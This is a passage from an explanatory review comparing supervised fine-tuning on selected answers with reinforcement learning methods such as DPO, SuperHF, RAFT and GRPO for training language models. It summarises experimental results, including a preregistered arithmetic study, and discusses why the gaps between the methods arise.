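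The dialogue experiment used preferred replies from Anthropic's data to fine-tune a pretrained 2.8-billion-parameter model, called Preferred-FT, because no suitable SFT model was available. GPT-4 then compared each method's replies with the preferred replies in the test set. Among methods that did not need many samples per question, only DPO improved on those replies. Choosing the best of 128 Preferred-FT replies gave results close to DPO's, so Preferred-FT could produce very good replies, but not reliably.

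### Keeping the judge and dropping reinforcement learning

SuperHF keeps the reward model and replaces only PPO. The current model generates a batch of answers, for example 16, and is trained for one step on the answer the reward model scores highest. It then generates new answers.

Mukobi and colleagues compared SuperHF and PPO by average reward on prompts outside the training set. Starting from pretrained LLaMA, only SuperHF raised the reward. Starting from a model fine-tuned on 12,379 demonstrations, both methods raised it, and SuperHF scored higher. The two performed about the same when GPT-4 judged the answers, and this comparison is probably more reliable because the reward model may overrate some answers. SuperHF took longer to train, but the experiment suggests that fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning if the developer has a reward model and keeps collecting new samples.

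Xiong and colleagues found something similar for mathematics in 2025, using a program rather than a reward model to check the answers. Their filtered method, RAFT, trained only on samples that earned a reward. It was competitive with PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But it also reduced output diversity, and a method that used incorrect answers eventually overtook it.

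### A preregistered comparison

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found a much larger gap. It used computer-generated problems with a single whole-number answer, so a program could check every answer exactly. A simple problem might be to multiply each multiple of 7 from 7 to 32 by 3 and add the results, which gives 210. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

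For fine-tuning, the model wrote 192 answers to each training problem before training began. The program discarded the wrong answers, and the model trained on the rest for several epochs. GRPO instead drew eight new answers to each of eight problems at every step, for 300 steps. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for each set of fine-tuning problems, but used a single published recipe for GRPO. The extra tuning for fine-tuning made it less likely that a badly tuned baseline would explain a win for reinforcement learning.

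The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and a "curated" set of the 73 mixed-difficulty problems that the pretrained model had answered correctly between one and seven times in eight attempts. The curated problems suit GRPO, which needs both right and wrong answers in a group. The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three training runs, with the model's most likely token chosen at each step. The pretrained model scored 67.3%.

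| Training problems | Fine-tuning on correct answers | Reinforcement learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

Only the comparison on curated problems was registered before training. Its 95% interval is 6.7 to 15.1 points. Reinforcement learning drew more samples on those problems (19,200 against 14,016), but the gaps were similar on the easy and mixed sets, where both methods had 19,200.

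Most of the improvement came on hard problems. The pretrained model solved 29% of these, the fine-tuned models between 23% and 30%, and the policies between 41% and 58%. But in a test on 100 problems, the pretrained model solved 98% at least once in 64 attempts, slightly more than the policies did. Reinforcement learning had made correct answers more reliable without increasing the number of problems the model could ever solve.

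Fine-tuning did raise accuracy when the models sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token, from 42.5% for the pretrained model to between 51% and 54% for the fine-tuned ones. However, a policy rewarded only for stating a final answer in the right format reached 60% on the same measure, so the fine-tuned models may mainly have learned to finish and format their answers. The policies trained on correctness reached 70% to 77%. A policy with random rewards fell to 47.7% on the main test, so running the algorithm was not enough by itself. Each of these two control rewards had only one training run.

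The policies also wrote longer answers and hit the length limit more often, and answers cut off at the limit counted as wrong. Even if every cut-off answer from the fine-tuned models had been right and every one from the policies wrong, reinforcement learning would still have led by 6 to 8 points. The study draws no conclusion from a set of larger and longer problems because too many of the policies' answers were cut off.

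The gap therefore seems real, but the experiment covered only one artificial task and one fairly small model. The program's judgements were always consistent, unlike those of human labelers, and all successes counted equally, whereas people can prefer one good answer to another. Because this version of fine-tuning barely improved on the pretrained model, the gap shows only that this version failed, not that filtered fine-tuning can't work.

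### How much do fresh samples explain?

After seeing the main test results, Chaudhry added an experiment with three rounds of fine-tuning, drawing new samples from the latest model before the second and third. Accuracy on the curated problems rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, which recovers 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The gain may not come entirely from the fresh samples, because the three-round version also took more training steps and used more correct answers. Testing the same model on a different machine could also change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

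Three rounds are still far fewer than the 300 times GRPO updated its samples. RAFT and SuperHF collected new samples at every iteration, which may be why they came much closer to matching reinforcement learning. If so, the useful distinction is between fixed and new data, and fine-tuning can use either.

But the studies also differed in their prompts. Chaudhry trained on at most 100 problems, while Xiong and colleagues drew theirs from about 860,000. Repeating 100 problems for several epochs may encourage a model to memorise particular solutions, even if it trains on many correct answers to each. Comparing these studies therefore can't show whether RAFT did better because its samples were fresher or because its problems were more varied.

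The selected answers were also unevenly distributed. About a third of the problems in the mixed set were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers used for fine-tuning (7%). GRPO sampled the same number of answers for each problem it visited, whatever the difficulty. Limiting the number of correct answers per problem would be an easy way to reduce this imbalance. Chaudhry suggests that this might narrow the gap, but did not test it.

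The study is evidence against the explanation that GRPO outperforms fine-tuning because it ignores problems that are too easy or too hard. The registered prediction was that fine-tuning on the curated problems would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with the full mixed set, a difference small enough to be noise, so choosing informative problems once, before training, didn't help. But GRPO's selection changes as the model improves. On the mixed set, the share of groups with no learning signal rose from under 30% at the start to between 61% and 70% at the end. A fixed set of problems can't reproduce that change, so the experiment doesn't show whether a continually updated selection would help.

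### Does it help to learn from failures?

After three rounds of fine-tuning, the gap with reinforcement learning was still 7.7 points. Reinforcement learning trained on incorrect answers as well as correct ones, which could explain some of this gap. It also used a higher learning rate, more samples and far more frequent updates, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

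Other experiments give better evidence about whether rejected answers are useful. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct mathematics solutions and found that adding a DPO term, which contrasted these with incorrect solutions, raised accuracy by about 8 points. Both versions used answers sampled before training, so fresh samples can't explain the difference. This result and DPO's lead over Preferred-FT suggest that discarding the rejected answers hurts performance.

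Some evidence suggests that models can also learn from failures alone. Xinyu Zhu and others, whose 2025 work Chaudhry summarises, tested rewards for correct answers and penalties for incorrect ones separately. Rewarding only correct answers made a single attempt more likely to succeed but reduced the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. Penalising only incorrect answers often matched GRPO. This may be because penalties let the model spread probability over several good answers, whereas rewards make the answers it already produces often even more likely.

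Some benefits of reinforcement learning don't depend on training on incorrect answers. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on freshly generated correct answers preserved unrelated abilities about as well as reinforcement learning did. Discarding incorrect answers may therefore slow learning of the new task without making the model forget more of what it already knew.

### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

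Swamy and colleagues argued in 2025 that judging an answer is easier to learn than generating one. If they are right, a reward model could learn more from a set of comparisons than a language model fine-tuned on the preferred answers.

Suppose people prefer sentences that use an unusual word correctly, and a developer has comparisons for 200 words. A reward model may learn to score sentences by whether they fit the word's definition, and it can then score sentences for thousands of other words. The language model can write those sentences, and reinforcement learning can favour the ones that score well. A model fine-tuned only on the 200 winning sentences must learn from them how to write a good sentence for a new word, and it may pick up their length, tone and subject instead. Mukobi and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping the reward model: it can extend people's judgements to a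 wider range of text.

The reward model contains no more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it is trained on. It has an advantage over fine-tuning on preferred answers only if judging answers is simpler to learn than writing them. That seems plausible for a summary that must not contradict its source, but less plausible for a question whose answer is one short fact, where recognising the right answer may take the same knowledge as writing it.

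Chaudhry's experiment can't test this argument, because a program gave both methods perfect judgements and neither had to learn how to judge. Reinforcement learning still did better, so easier judging can't explain that gap, although it could add to RLHF's advantage when a reward model has to learn from people.

*RLSR* is more relevant, though it used demonstrations instead of preferred answers. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 100,000 examples, once with ordinary SFT and once with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers close in meaning to the targets. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, SFT won 21.0% of comparisons, reinforcement learning won 26.3%, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning won 30.7%. The same demonstrations thus improved the model more when they were used to score its new answers. But the reinforcement learning model also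 trained on those new answers, including poor ones, so this result can't separate easier scoring from the other explanations. The two methods also used different learning rates and software.

DPO's summarization results are harder to reconcile with the claim that a separate reward model is needed. PPO had a reward model and additional unlabelled Reddit posts, which should have helped it generalize people's preferences. Yet when Rafailov and colleagues tested both policies on news articles, a type of text neither had seen during this training, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's only 26%. PPO can perform badly for reasons unrelated to its reward model, so the result counts as much against this implementation of PPO as against the argument for a separate reward model.

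A cleaner test would train a reward model on one set of human comparisons, then fine-tune three copies of the language model. The first copy would learn from the preferred answers in that set, the second from fresh samples chosen by the reward model, and the third from fresh samples chosen by people under the same instructions. If the second copy did much better than the first but no better than the third, the fresh samples would probably explain the gain, and the reward model would mainly save human labour. Adding rejected answers to each version would then show how much they contribute.
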